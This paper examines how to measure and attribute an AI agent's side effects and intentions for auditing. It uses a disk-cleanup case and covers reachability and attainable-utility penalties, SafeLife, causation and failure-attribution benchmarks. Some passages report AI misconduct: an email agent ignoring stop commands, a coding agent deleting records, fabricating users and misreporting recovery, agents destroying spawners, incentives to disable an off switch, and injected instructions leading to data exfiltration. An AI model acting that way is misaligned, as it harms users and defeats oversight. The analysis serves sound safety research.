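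"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. Armstrong and Levinstein defined it as never switching the AI on. Krakovna and colleagues used an agent that is running but always chooses a *no-op*, an action with the same effect as being turned off for one step. These could be very different for an agent with a job to do, because if the company had never started the agent, an administrator might have cleared the disk by hand. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Kosoy, whose reference point is how well things would go if the agent always handed the decision to a human. That would be the right comparison for a company deciding whether the agent is worth using, but a poor one for an auditor, who would have to guess which files the administrator would have deleted.

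### Measuring the distance

Gigabytes measure free space well enough, but an agent may change many things that have no common unit. One early solution was to measure how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. This *unreachability* measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

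Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* instead, which counts how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let $R(x;y)$ be how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. It is 1 if the agent is already there, and each step on the quickest route multiplies it by a discount factor $\gamma$ of at most 1. If there is no route, it is 0. The distance between the actual state $s$ and the baseline state $b$ is the average loss of reachability over all $N$ possible states $z$:

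$$d_{RR}(s, b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{z} \max\big\{0,\; R(b;z) - R(s;z)\big\}$$

Suppose a file can be in its folder, in the trash or gone. One command is enough to move it between the folder and the trash, or to erase it from either place, but nobody can recover an erased file. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reachabilities are:

| From | To "in the folder" | To "in the trash" | To "gone" |
|---|---|---|---|
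| In the folder (the baseline) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| In the trash | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Gone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent moves the file to the trash, the only loss is 0.1 in the first column, and the distance is $0.1/3 \approx 0.03$. If it erases the file, the losses are 1 and 0.9, and the distance is $1.9/3 \approx 0.63$. With $\gamma = 1$, the distance for moving the file to the trash would be 0, because the agent can undo the move.

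*Attainable utility preservation*, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies $M$ auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task, and the measure is how much the agent's ability to earn each of them has changed. Krakovna and colleagues write it in the same form as their own:

$$d_{AU}(s, b) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \big|V_i(s) - V_i(b)\big|$$

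Here $V_i(s)$ is the most reward of type $i$ that the agent could collect starting from $s$, with later rewards discounted. For the same file, suppose one auxiliary goal gives a point for every step the file is in its folder, and the other gives a point for every step it is gone. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a point at every step is worth 10 in total if the points start now and 9 if they start one step later.

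| State | Value for "in the folder" | Value for "gone" | Distance from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the folder (the baseline) | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| In the trash | 9 | 9 | $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$ |
| Gone | 0 | 10 | $(10 + 1)/2 = 5.5$ |

Erasing the file makes the second goal slightly easier to achieve, and this gain also counts towards the distance. Relative reachability counts only losses. Turner and colleagues count gains too because a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage an agent from disabling its off switch when a person is about to shut it down. Disabling the switch makes the agent better able to achieve almost any goal. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also get in the way of improvements that people want.

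In training, Turner and colleagues apply the idea to actions:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$R$ is the reward for the task, $\varnothing$ is the no-op, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is what the agent could earn on auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The denominator cancels the units of the auxiliary rewards, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Rather surprisingly, five randomly generated goals were enough in the tests, probably because breaking things interferes with many goals at once.

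### Interference and offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in *gridworlds*, which are simulated rooms made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent's only task is to reach a certain square, which it can do equally fast with or without touching the dish. With the starting-state baseline, agents trained on either relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt, because once the person ate it, the room could not return to its starting state. This behavior is called *interference*. With the inaction and stepwise baselines, agents left the dish alone.

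The unreachability measure did not cause interference even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent could never get back to the starting state. The penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did, so it had no influence.

In another room, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns its reward by taking the vase off. With the inaction baseline, agents trained on discounted relative reachability rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken if they had done nothing, so they received a penalty at every step while it was intact. Undoing the benefit of a task to cancel a penalty is called *offsetting*. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because the agent is penalized for the rescue only once, when it earns the reward.

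In the disk case, an agent trained with the starting-state baseline would have a reason to stop the scheduled job from deleting the old logs. One trained with the inaction baseline, and rewarded as soon as the server had 30 GB free, would have a reason to fill the space again before the backup started.

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed one part of their method at a time:

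| Version | Avoids interference | Avoids offsetting | Leaves the off switch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline, gains and losses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starting-state baseline | No | Yes | No |
| Inaction baseline | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stepwise baseline, losses only | Yes | Yes | No |

The stepwise baseline, however, can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the vase being on the belt. The error can be large, as the off switch example shows. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the agent stays on, and the agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it now gains only one point. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues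 used, staying on forever is worth 250 points, and a comparison with actually being shut down would have penalized the agent for all of them.

The remedy is to compare two *rollouts*, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing for a while, and one in which it does nothing throughout. The vase breaks only in the first. In the disk case, the report service might not have needed the cache until some minutes after the agent deleted it, so a comparison at 02:00 alone would have shown a smaller cache folder and no problem with the reports.

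Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that such an agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) use the same example in *SafeLife 1.0* to warn that the agent may even decide that the least disruptive action is to let go of the wheel.

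### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife as a harder test than a room with one vase. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns reward by building patterns in marked squares or removing red patterns. Green patterns don't affect its reward but are easy to wreck. Some levels contain *spawners*, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

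A full account of an agent's effects, they wrote, would need theories of causality and moral responsibility, and they settled for a heuristic. Because of the spawners, there is no single state that the board would have reached without the agent, so they compared two distributions:

1. They ran a copy of the starting board without the agent for as long as the agent had played, then for another 1,000 steps, and recorded how often each kind of cell occupied each square.
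2. They took the board as the agent had left it, ran it for another 1,000 steps, and recorded the same thing.
3. They computed the *earth mover's distance* between the two records, which is roughly the least work needed to turn one into the other by shifting cells around. A cell moved a short way adds little, and a cell created or destroyed adds a full unit.

They used this inaction baseline only for scoring. They trained some agents with an added penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table gives some of the results on removing red patterns, as shares of the maximum possible on each level.

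| Level | $\lambda$ | Task completed | Side effects on green | Side effects on yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | |
| No spawners | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | |
| No spawners | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 | |
| Spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |

The penalty reduced the damage without spawners, though the agents did somewhat worse at the task, but it made them far more destructive when spawners were present. Chance alone produces a yellow score of about 0.1, so the agents with no penalty had hardly disturbed the yellow cells. As in the sushi problem, though on a much larger board, the agents with a penalty suppressed these cells because every new one was a departure from the starting state. Wainwright and Eckersley report that such an agent would rather destroy the spawners than let them work.

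In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried attainable utility preservation on SafeLife. Their single auxiliary goal came from a neural network trained to compress views of the board into one number. On a building task with spawners, their agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. On a removal task without spawners, it cut side effects by only a quarter, and the crude starting-state penalty did much better. They explain that nothing else was changing on those boards, so distance from the starting state was close to the side effects being scored. By the same reasoning, an auditor needs only a before-and-after comparison if an agent worked in a sandbox where no other program was running.

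### Language-model agents

These methods are hard to apply to a language-model agent on a real server. Relative reachability in its exact form needs a value for every pair of states, and Krakovna and colleagues computed the no-op outcomes with a perfect model of the environment. Nobody has such a model of a company's server or can rerun Tuesday night without the agent. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* describes a self-driving car with an incomplete model. The car drives fast through puddles and soaks pedestrians because nothing in its model makes splashing them undesirable.

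Some later papers keep parts of the earlier methods. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave, but penalizes only negative changes. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the attainable-utility penalty but compare evaluators' scores for a proposed action and for a cautious default. *Task Success Is Not Enough* uses a list of permissions, so it needs no inaction baseline, but it measures noncompliance rather than the amount of harm.

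*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) avoids much of the computation by having each tool declare its effects in advance. It sorts tools into four groups: those that only compute something from their inputs, those that read the state, those that change the state in a correctable way, and those that do something that can't be undone. Sending an email goes in the last group because the recipients will have read it, even though the only change to the mailbox is an added message.

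Their office environment is a simulation, so they can also replay a session with one call left out. If the final state is the same and there are no new errors, they count the call as unnecessary. This amounts to a but-for test on a single call. In the disk case, the call that set a permission to its existing value would count as unnecessary, as long as the state doesn't include timestamps.

The most explicit recent definition is in a working paper on insurance for AI agents. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging an agent for the risk of each action before it acts, and so has to say which actions count. Chen divides the state into an internal part and an external part, $s^{\text{ext}}$, made up of components that a contract designates, such as databases, ledgers, security permissions and messages to other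 people. An action $a$ is *side-effect-bearing* if it meets two conditions:

1. It changes the probabilities of what happens next to at least one designated component, compared with a null action $\varnothing$. In symbols, $P(s^{\text{ext}}_{t+1} \mid do(a)) \neq P(s^{\text{ext}}_{t+1} \mid do(\varnothing))$, where $do$ marks an intervention.
2. The agent cannot freely and instantly reverse the change by itself, within limits of time and cost that the contract sets.

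The first condition applies the stepwise baseline only to things that somebody has agreed to care about. It gives sensible answers in the disk case if the contract designates the server's files and permissions. Listing folders and repeating an existing permission don't count, but deleting the cache does. The restriction also solves the earlier problem that every running program changes the computer's memory. Chen explicitly excludes internal reasoning.

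An auditor should probably drop the second condition. If the agent had kept a copy of the cache and could have restored it within the contract's limits, deleting it would not have counted as side-effect-bearing, even though the reports would have stopped until the agent restored it. Excluding such a deletion may be reasonable for setting a price, but it leaves a real change out of the record. The definition also covers only changes one step ahead. A command that schedules a deletion for next week alters no file today, so it counts only if the contract designates the schedule itself.

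Chen sets the price by comparing the action with a *safe default*, the least committing way to pursue the same aim, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. The contract must fix this default in advance so that the agent's operator can't pick a flattering one afterwards. Auditors should also fix baselines in advance, because a vendor who wanted credit for freeing space would prefer the starting state as the baseline, which adds 8 GB to the agent's total.

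### Intent and backup causes

None of these measures depends on what the agent was trying to do. Wainwright and Eckersley give two reasons why their agents damaged green patterns. Sometimes the agents played badly and did it by mistake, but more often the quickest way to earn reward went through a green pattern. The damage gets the same score in either case. A penalty of this kind also doesn't distinguish the goal of a task from its by-products. Deleting the cache is a large deviation from every baseline, whether or not the agent's goal was to free the space.

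The measures also fail where a backup cause would have produced the same state. In the cleaner variant, where another program would have deleted the cache at 03:00, the cache is gone at 04:00 with or without the agent. The agent's effect on the cache at 04:00 is therefore zero on the inaction baseline, although the agent deleted it. Replaying the session without the deletion would also show no effect, so the call would look unnecessary. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge the general problem when they discuss the spilled coffee.

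The stepwise baseline does a little better, because the cache disappears at 02:00 in one rollout and at 03:00 in the other. But the score then depends on how much weight the discount factor gives that hour. If the agent had deleted the cache one second before the cleaner was due to run, the score would be close to zero, even though the agent still deleted it.

The inaction baseline can also produce the opposite error. With only 13 GB free, the colleague might not have had room to install the new software. In that case, the software's presence on the server counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the colleague's action is attributed to the agent, because the baseline measures what depended on the agent rather than what the agent did.

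The comparison is still useful, because a company deciding whether to restore the cache or change the agent's instructions needs to know what would have happened without the agent's action. An audit entry can include this next to the finding about what caused the state.

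## Whether the action was the AI agent's own

The measures in the last section assume that the agent deleted the cache. Someone might object that software doesn't act, or that the deletion was the act of whoever started the program, approved the command or wrote the text that prompted it.

### Whether software can be a doer

Davidson held that an event is someone's action only if it is intentional under some description. In one of his examples, a man spills a cup of coffee. If he thought it was tea and meant to pour it out, spilling the coffee was his action, because he intended to spill what was in the cup. Spilling it was not his action if he did so only because someone jogged his arm.

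Hyman and the philosopher Anthony Kenny think this condition fits only some actions. A wasp stings, an acid dissolves zinc and the wind blows down a fence, and none of them need intend anything. On this view, an AI agent can be a doer whether or not it has a mind, but the scheduled job that deleted the old logs is a doer in the same sense.

On Davidson's view, deleting the cache was the AI agent's own action only if the agent has intentions, which for him require wants and beliefs. If it has none, the deletion may still have been an action of the operator, the person or company that deployed the agent. The operator started the program intentionally, and according to Davidson people cause what their actions cause. So the operator deleted the cache without knowing it, much as the man at the light switch alerted the prowler. This account is consistent, but it implies that operators personally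 do everything their programs do.

Hyman's sense is more useful for naming the doer in an audit, which can report intention as a separate finding. The coffee example still helps distinguish mistakes from malfunctions. The agent that tried to delete a file named "~" and erased its user's home directory resembles the man who mistook coffee for tea, because the model chose that command. If a bug in the harness had sent a delete command that the model never wrote, the case would be more like the jogged arm.

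### Where the agent ends

A bug in the harness is an outside influence only if the harness isn't part of the agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent as the model together with its execution loop and its tools, such as browsers and messaging interfaces. On this definition, the faulty command came from inside the agent, so it was more like a muscle spasm than an arm jogged by someone else.

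The boundary also affects whether we say that an agent disobeyed. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes a researcher at Meta who let an agent called OpenClaw sort her email. She told it to suggest what to delete and to do nothing until she said so. The agent's memory system dropped this instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. If the agent is only the model, it didn't disobey that instruction, which was no longer in its input. If the agent includes the memory system, it forgot what she had told it. (It also kept going when she sent stop commands from her phone, until she terminated the process.)

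The wider boundary is better for establishing who deleted the messages, because a model can't delete anything without the software around it. Looking at the parts separately helps in deciding what to repair. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) sorts failures into nine categories, including the agent, its authority, its environment and the evaluator, and lets a reviewer assign primary and contributing causes. If an AI travel agent proposes a purchase over its budget, and the budget was correct, the failure concerns the agent and its authority. If nobody supplied a valid accessibility rule, the failure may lie in the information the agent had about the world. If two source systems have conflicting records of whether a shipment took place, the reviewer can leave the case contested.

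The same model can run in thousands of sessions at once, each with its own inputs and permissions. Only one session sent the command to delete the cache, so the action belongs to the copy running in that session. Other copies might well have done the same in its place, though, which is a reason to change the model and not just end the session.

Copies can also act as a group, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under Alvarez and Hyman's definition, several agents can cause an event jointly. Merely running the same model doesn't make copies a group, any more than going to the same school makes people one. But if two copies follow a shared plan and delete 13 GB each, an auditor can record a deletion for each copy and attribute the total of 26 GB freed to the two together.

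### Instructions, approvals and delegation

Attackers sometimes put text in web pages and files to redirect any AI agent that reads it. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a browsing agent that reads such an *injected instruction* and starts sending out private data. The agent sends the data, although the attacker caused it to do so. Ruben's businesswoman likewise causes what her hitman does, but a hitman knows what he is doing. A closer comparison is a poisoner who gets an unsuspecting nurse to inject a patient with a fatal dose. Criminal law treats the poisoner as the killer, although the nurse gave the injection.

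An injected instruction works by influencing which tool call the model chooses. With the malicious build script that Zhong and colleagues describe, the attacker didn't need to influence that choice. An auditor should record that the agent ran the build and that the script read the login key.

If the harness waits for a person to approve a command, the approval is a but-for cause of the command's effects, but a person who approves a deletion does not thereby perform it. If the agent only suggests the command and the person types it, the person performs the action.

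People also tend to approve one operation at a time. Huang points out that a record might show forty-seven approvals but not what they would lead to together. According to Huang, engineers at Amazon had authorized a tool to help with coding, but nobody had authorized its decision to delete and recreate a cloud environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. An auditor should therefore record the description that the person saw, because someone who approved "delete the cache" hasn't necessarily approved interrupting the reports.

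When one agent delegates to another, whether we can say that the first agent did something depends on the verb, as it did with the meal that Eric cooked and Jane ate. If an agent has another agent clear the disk, we can say that the first agent freed up space, but not that it ran the delete command. *AgentWebBench* (2026) uses a fixed rule to divide failed searches between a user's agent and the content agents that it consults. The failure belongs to the user's agent if it never contacted a content agent that held a correct document, and to the content agents otherwise. The rule is easy to apply, but it seems unfair to blame the content agents when the user's agent asked the right one a badly worded question.

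### When a later act breaks the chain

According to Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law*, a second person's act normally breaks the causal chain between the first person's act and the harm if it is free, deliberate and informed, and exploits the situation to bring about the harm. Suppose someone throws a lit cigarette into bracken and a forest fire follows. If a breeze fanned the flames, the smoker caused the fire, but if the flames were dying out and a stranger poured petrol on them, the stranger caused it. An act done by mistake or under threat doesn't break the chain.

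Structural causal models contain no such rule, and the fire depends on the cigarette in both versions. Hart and Honoré's rule is therefore better for deciding whom to hold responsible than for finding the causes. An auditor can list the causes first and then apply the rule.

In the disk case, the colleague chose to install the new software and presumably knew what it was. Even if the software wouldn't have fit without the agent's deletion, the rule implies that the agent didn't cause it to be there. This result is more sensible than the one the inaction baseline gives.

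The deletion was not a but-for cause of the failed backup, so there was no causal chain from the agent to the failure for the colleague to break. This case is also different because we don't know whether the colleague knew about the backup. If they didn't, they made no informed choice to stop it when they filled the disk, so their act would not have broken a chain even if there had been one.

Hart and Honoré were writing about human beings, and an AI agent that acts only in Hyman's broad sense is more like the breeze than the stranger with the petrol. To say that an agent's act broke the causal chain from its operator, as the stranger's act did, we would have to show that the agent acted freely, knew what it was doing and wasn't just carrying out its task. The best candidate would be an agent that understood a prohibition and deliberately ignored it.

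Huang describes a somewhat similar incident. An investor set limits for a coding agent from Replit and wrote the key ones in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 executive records, made up 4,000 users to cover the damage, and wrongly told him that nobody could recover the data. This doesn't establish that the agent understood the limits when it deleted the records.

Even if the agent acted freely, the operator may still be liable. Hart and Honoré recognized that people can be liable for harm done by someone else if they induced it, or if they provided the opportunity for it when they should have guarded against it. A decorator who leaves a client's house unlocked may have to pay for what a thief takes, even though the thief acts freely. An operator who gives an unpredictable agent the ability to delete important data is in much the same position.

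### Effects that pass through other agents

Under Hart and Honoré's rule, a causal chain is either broken or intact. In *Agent-Specific Effects* (2024), Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues instead measure how much of an action's effect passes through other agents' responses. In their main example, an AI system recommends treatments for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and a clinician can override it.

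Suppose the AI recommended treatment C, the clinician accepted it and the patient died. If the AI had recommended treatment E, the patient would have lived. This may be because E is the better treatment. But it may also be because the clinician would have distrusted E and given something else. To separate these explanations, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three worlds:

1. The AI recommends E, and everyone responds naturally. We note what the clinician does.
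2. The AI recommends C, as it really did. We note what the AI does afterwards.
3. The AI recommends C and afterwards acts as it did in the second world, but the clinician acts as in the first.

The clinician-specific effect is the difference that the clinician's changed behavior makes to the outcome:

$$P(y_3 \mid \tau) - P(y \mid \tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the record of what really happened, $y$ is the patient's survival, and $y_3$ is survival in the third world. The second term is 0 if the patient died. If the clinician accepts every recommendation, the third world is the same as the second and the effect is zero.

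Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the measure in a simulation with patients, an AI and a clinician. For treatments that had failed, they found the alternative actions that would have given at least a 0.8 probability of success. A trust setting controlled how readily the clinician accepted the AI's recommendations. At a trust of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. At full trust, the effect fell to 0. An older measure, which follows paths through a causal diagram, could find an effect through the clinician even when the clinician followed the AI blindly.

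These numbers show that much of an AI's apparent effect can depend on how people respond to it, but we can infer little about real hospitals from them. The calculation relies on an assumption about how chance affects each variable. In a separate simulation, an error in part of this assumption could make the estimates much worse, although the sepsis results were fairly stable under other versions of the assumption.

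In the disk case, suppose the colleague would not have had room for the software if the agent had left the cache alone. The backup would still have failed, so by the same comparison the deletion's total effect on the backup is zero. But if the agent deletes the cache and the colleague behaves as if it hadn't, the colleague installs nothing, 39 GB stays free and the backup succeeds. The deletion's effect through the colleague is therefore as large as it can be. The total is still zero because the deletion made room for the backup but also let the colleague install software that took up the space the backup needed.

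A large effect through the colleague doesn't imply that the colleague did anything wrong. It shows only that the colleague's response made the difference.

### Finding the component responsible for a failure

When several AI agents work together and their task fails, the log usually shows which agent took each step, but developers still need to know which step to correct. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) apply a but-for test to one step at a time. They call a mistake *decisive* if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to fit, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest.

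The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They spent about 84 hours on the work, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. When language models tried to identify the responsible agent and step from the logs, the best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

Newer results are better but vary widely between tests. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built a benchmark called TraceElephant from 220 failures. It includes the components' inputs as well as outputs, and covers the parts of a single agent as well as teams of agents. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, trained a small network to rank the steps in a log, using a language model's internal activations as it reads the log.

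| Benchmark | Method | Right agent or component | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best results of Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant | Full trace, Chen and colleagues | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | Full trace and reruns, Chen and colleagues | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When | ReCast, Jin and colleagues | Not given | 41.6% |
| Who&When Pro | ReCast, Jin and colleagues | Not given | 91.4% |

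The last figure is much less impressive than it looks. The failures in Who&When Pro come from inserting one error into a run, and Jin and colleagues trained ReCast on other examples from the same benchmark. Random guessing finds the right step about 26% of the time on Who&When Pro, compared with 16% and 6% on the two parts of Who&When. The 41.6% is a better guide to performance on failures that nobody inserted. In the TraceElephant tests, the method also had the correct answer to the task, which an auditor may not have.

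The benchmarks can also assign blame to different steps. Suppose one agent makes up a fact and a verifier, whose job is to catch such errors, lets it through. Zhang and colleagues' rule would normally pick the step with the made-up fact, because it came first. Chen and colleagues' rule picks the verifier's step, in effect blaming an omission, because the system could still recover until then.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether most failures have one right answer. In up to about 60% of cases, the paper's experts disagreed about which steps were responsible. One expert may expect an agent to search the web before writing code, while another accepts either order. The paper recommends listing several steps that could be responsible, with reasons for each. If the paper is right, some of the "wrong" answers in the table were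 reasonable.

All the methods in the table except the reruns rely on reading a finished record. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a record can't distinguish a step that caused the failure from one that merely accompanied it. They want researchers to restore the system to an earlier moment, change only what the agent sees of its history, and let it continue.

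Restoring a system exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Restored copies of each state always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed. Restoring that position removed the differences. An auditor who compared the copies only with each other would have missed the problem.

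### Who has to answer for the act

The law often attributes an act to someone who didn't perform it. Under agency law, if a shop assistant sells a lamp, the shop has to deliver it.

Courts can reach a similar result for software by other routes. Desai and Riedl mention Air Canada, which was liable after its customer service chatbot promised a price that the airline didn't want to offer. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. They also describe a business owner who honored prices that his AI tools had wrongly quoted to customers. In both cases, a person or company had to take responsibility for the software's quote.

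Holding an agent's owner answerable requires identifying the owner, which Chocron and colleagues explain is difficult when the agent uses a model hosted by another company, the vendor. The victim sees what the agent did but doesn't know which vendor account it used. The vendor has a record of the account and its model calls, but doesn't see what the agent did with the model's output.

One proposed way to trace an AI agent is to put a distinctive piece of text, such as an unusual reference code, where the agent will read it. An authorized body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, then asks the model's vendor to search its logs for that text within a short period. The method worked almost perfectly when operators weren't trying to hide, but it can't find agents whose operators run the model on their own machines.

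A match identifies a session and an account. The session is evidence of which running copy of the agent acted. The account shows whom to contact, but its owner may not have expected the action, for example if an injected instruction redirected the agent. An audit entry should therefore name the program that ran the command separately from the person or company accountable for it.

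## Intended, foreseen and accidental effects

An auditor can know which program deleted the cache, and which company is responsible, without knowing whether the program did it to free space or to stop the reports. Philosophers have studied the difference between intending an effect and merely causing it mostly through human cases, often from war. Their distinctions can apply to the AI agent in the disk case if it chooses steps towards a target, whether or not it has a mind like ours.

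### Intentional under a description

For Anscombe, an action is intentional under a description if a "why?" that asks for the agent's reason applies to it. Her man at the pump can say why he is pumping, but if we ask why he is scaring the squirrel, he will say he didn't know he was. His answer shows that the question doesn't apply, so he isn't scaring the squirrel intentionally.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson holds that an action is intentional under a description if the agent's reason explains it under that description. A reason is a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. For example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He may also want a cream soda and believe that Gus has some, which would make sense of the trip too. For Davidson, the reason Larry acted on is the one that caused him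 to go. Similarly, an auditor may find a purpose that would make sense of an AI agent's command even though the agent ran it for a different reason.

So we can't freely swap one true description for another when we talk about intention. In the disk case, "the cache" and "the folder the report service depends on" refer to the same folder, so the agent couldn't delete one without deleting the other. But the agent may not have known that the report service depended on the folder, so it may have deleted the folder intentionally only under the first description. An auditor who writes "the agent intentionally deleted data that the reports needed" has added a claim about what the agent knew.

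The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses a different man at the pump, who works for wages and keeps pumping after he realizes that the water is poisoned. He doesn't plan or want to poison the household, but the entry treats him as poisoning it intentionally, so people can do something intentionally without intending it.

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, reaches the same conclusion with a video game example. He imagines playing two games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets. He hits the first target through skill, and seems to hit it intentionally. If that required intending to hit it, he must also have intended to hit the second, because he was trying equally hard at both. He would have intended two things he knew couldn't both happen, which is irrational.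 But trying for each target is sensible, so Bratman concludes that he hit the first intentionally without intending to hit it.

Still, the player was trying to hit the target, so hitting it was an intended effect, while the man who works for wages did not intend the poisoning. It is therefore clearer to ask whether an effect was one of the agent's ends or means than whether the agent caused it "intentionally".

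### Ends, means, side effects and accidents

Bratman notes that Jeremy Bentham distinguished *directly* intentional consequences from *obliquely* intentional ones. A consequence is directly intentional if the prospect of it helped move the person to act. It is obliquely intentional if the person expected it but acted for the sake of something else. Bentham's example was the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot during a hunt. Bentham imagined several versions of what Tyrrel had in mind, and they correspond to four kinds of effect.

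| Kind of effect | Tyrrel | The disk case |
|---|---|---|
| End | He kills the king out of hatred | The server has at least 30 GB free |
| Means | He kills the king in order to rob him | The cache is gone |
| Foreseen side effect | He aims at a stag, seeing that he may well hit the king | The reports stop, and the agent knew they would |
| Accident | The danger to the king never occurs to him | The reports stop, and the agent had no idea they would |

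Bentham called the first two directly intentional, the third obliquely intentional and the fourth unintentional. It is better to call only the first two *intended*, since calling the third a kind of intention hides a real difference. *Intention, Character, and Double Effect* describes agents as seeking their intended effects but merely causing their foreseen side effects.

The last two rows describe the same outage after the same command, and differ only in what the agent knew. An accident in this sense may still be the agent's fault, but failing to check which programs used the cache doesn't mean the agent intended the outage.

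Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, argues that a rational decision includes the bad effects a person has noticed, but that the person's intention doesn't have to include them. Suppose a father realizes that he can't both pick up his child from school and get to a job interview. If he decides to go to the interview and merely predicts that he won't be at the school, he hasn't really settled what to do. His decision has to include missing the pickup, even if he doesn't intend to miss it.

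Rozeboom's explanation is that we can't deliberate about an option without giving it an end. Suppose a woman is considering whether to ask for a holiday off so that she can watch her son march in a parade. She notices that her request would also distract her supervisor from her colleagues' poor work. She would like that too, but it wouldn't be her purpose in asking. According to Rozeboom, while she deliberates she already has a conditional intention to ask in order to see the parade, if she decides to ask. When she decides to ask, she accepts both effects, but her intention is still to see the parade.

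If an AI agent writes "this may interrupt the reports, but the backup matters more" and then deletes the cache, the sentence is good evidence that the agent foresaw the interruption, but not that the interruption was one of its aims. Even a remark that the interruption would be welcome wouldn't settle whether the agent intended it.

### Bratman's tests

Di Nucci's *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* quotes at length from Bratman's 1987 book on planning, which has a more detailed version of the two bombers used to illustrate double effect. Both bombers want to weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children and terrorizing the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, and knows this will also destroy the school next to it and kill the children there. He has worried a lot about the children but has decided that destroying the plant is worth the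 cost.

Bratman thinks intentions are parts of plans. In *Rational Planning Agency* (Bratman, 2017), he writes that plans present us with problems about means, filter the possible solutions and guide what we do. Each of these roles gives us a test for whether someone intends an effect:

1. **The agent reasons about how to bring it about.** Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for example by choosing an hour when they will be in school. Strategic Bomber has to work out only how to destroy the plant.
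2. **The agent rules out options that conflict with it.** Bratman imagines a troop movement that would be useful in itself but would alarm the enemy into evacuating the children. Terror Bomber has a reason to reject it, because it would ruin his plan. Strategic Bomber doesn't.
3. **The agent adjusts its efforts if it fails to occur.** If the children move to another school, Terror Bomber will change his target. Strategic Bomber won't follow them, but he will go back if the plant is still standing.

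The children's deaths pass all three tests for Terror Bomber and fail all three for Strategic Bomber. (Bratman adds that he isn't denying that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally, which fits his view of the video game.)

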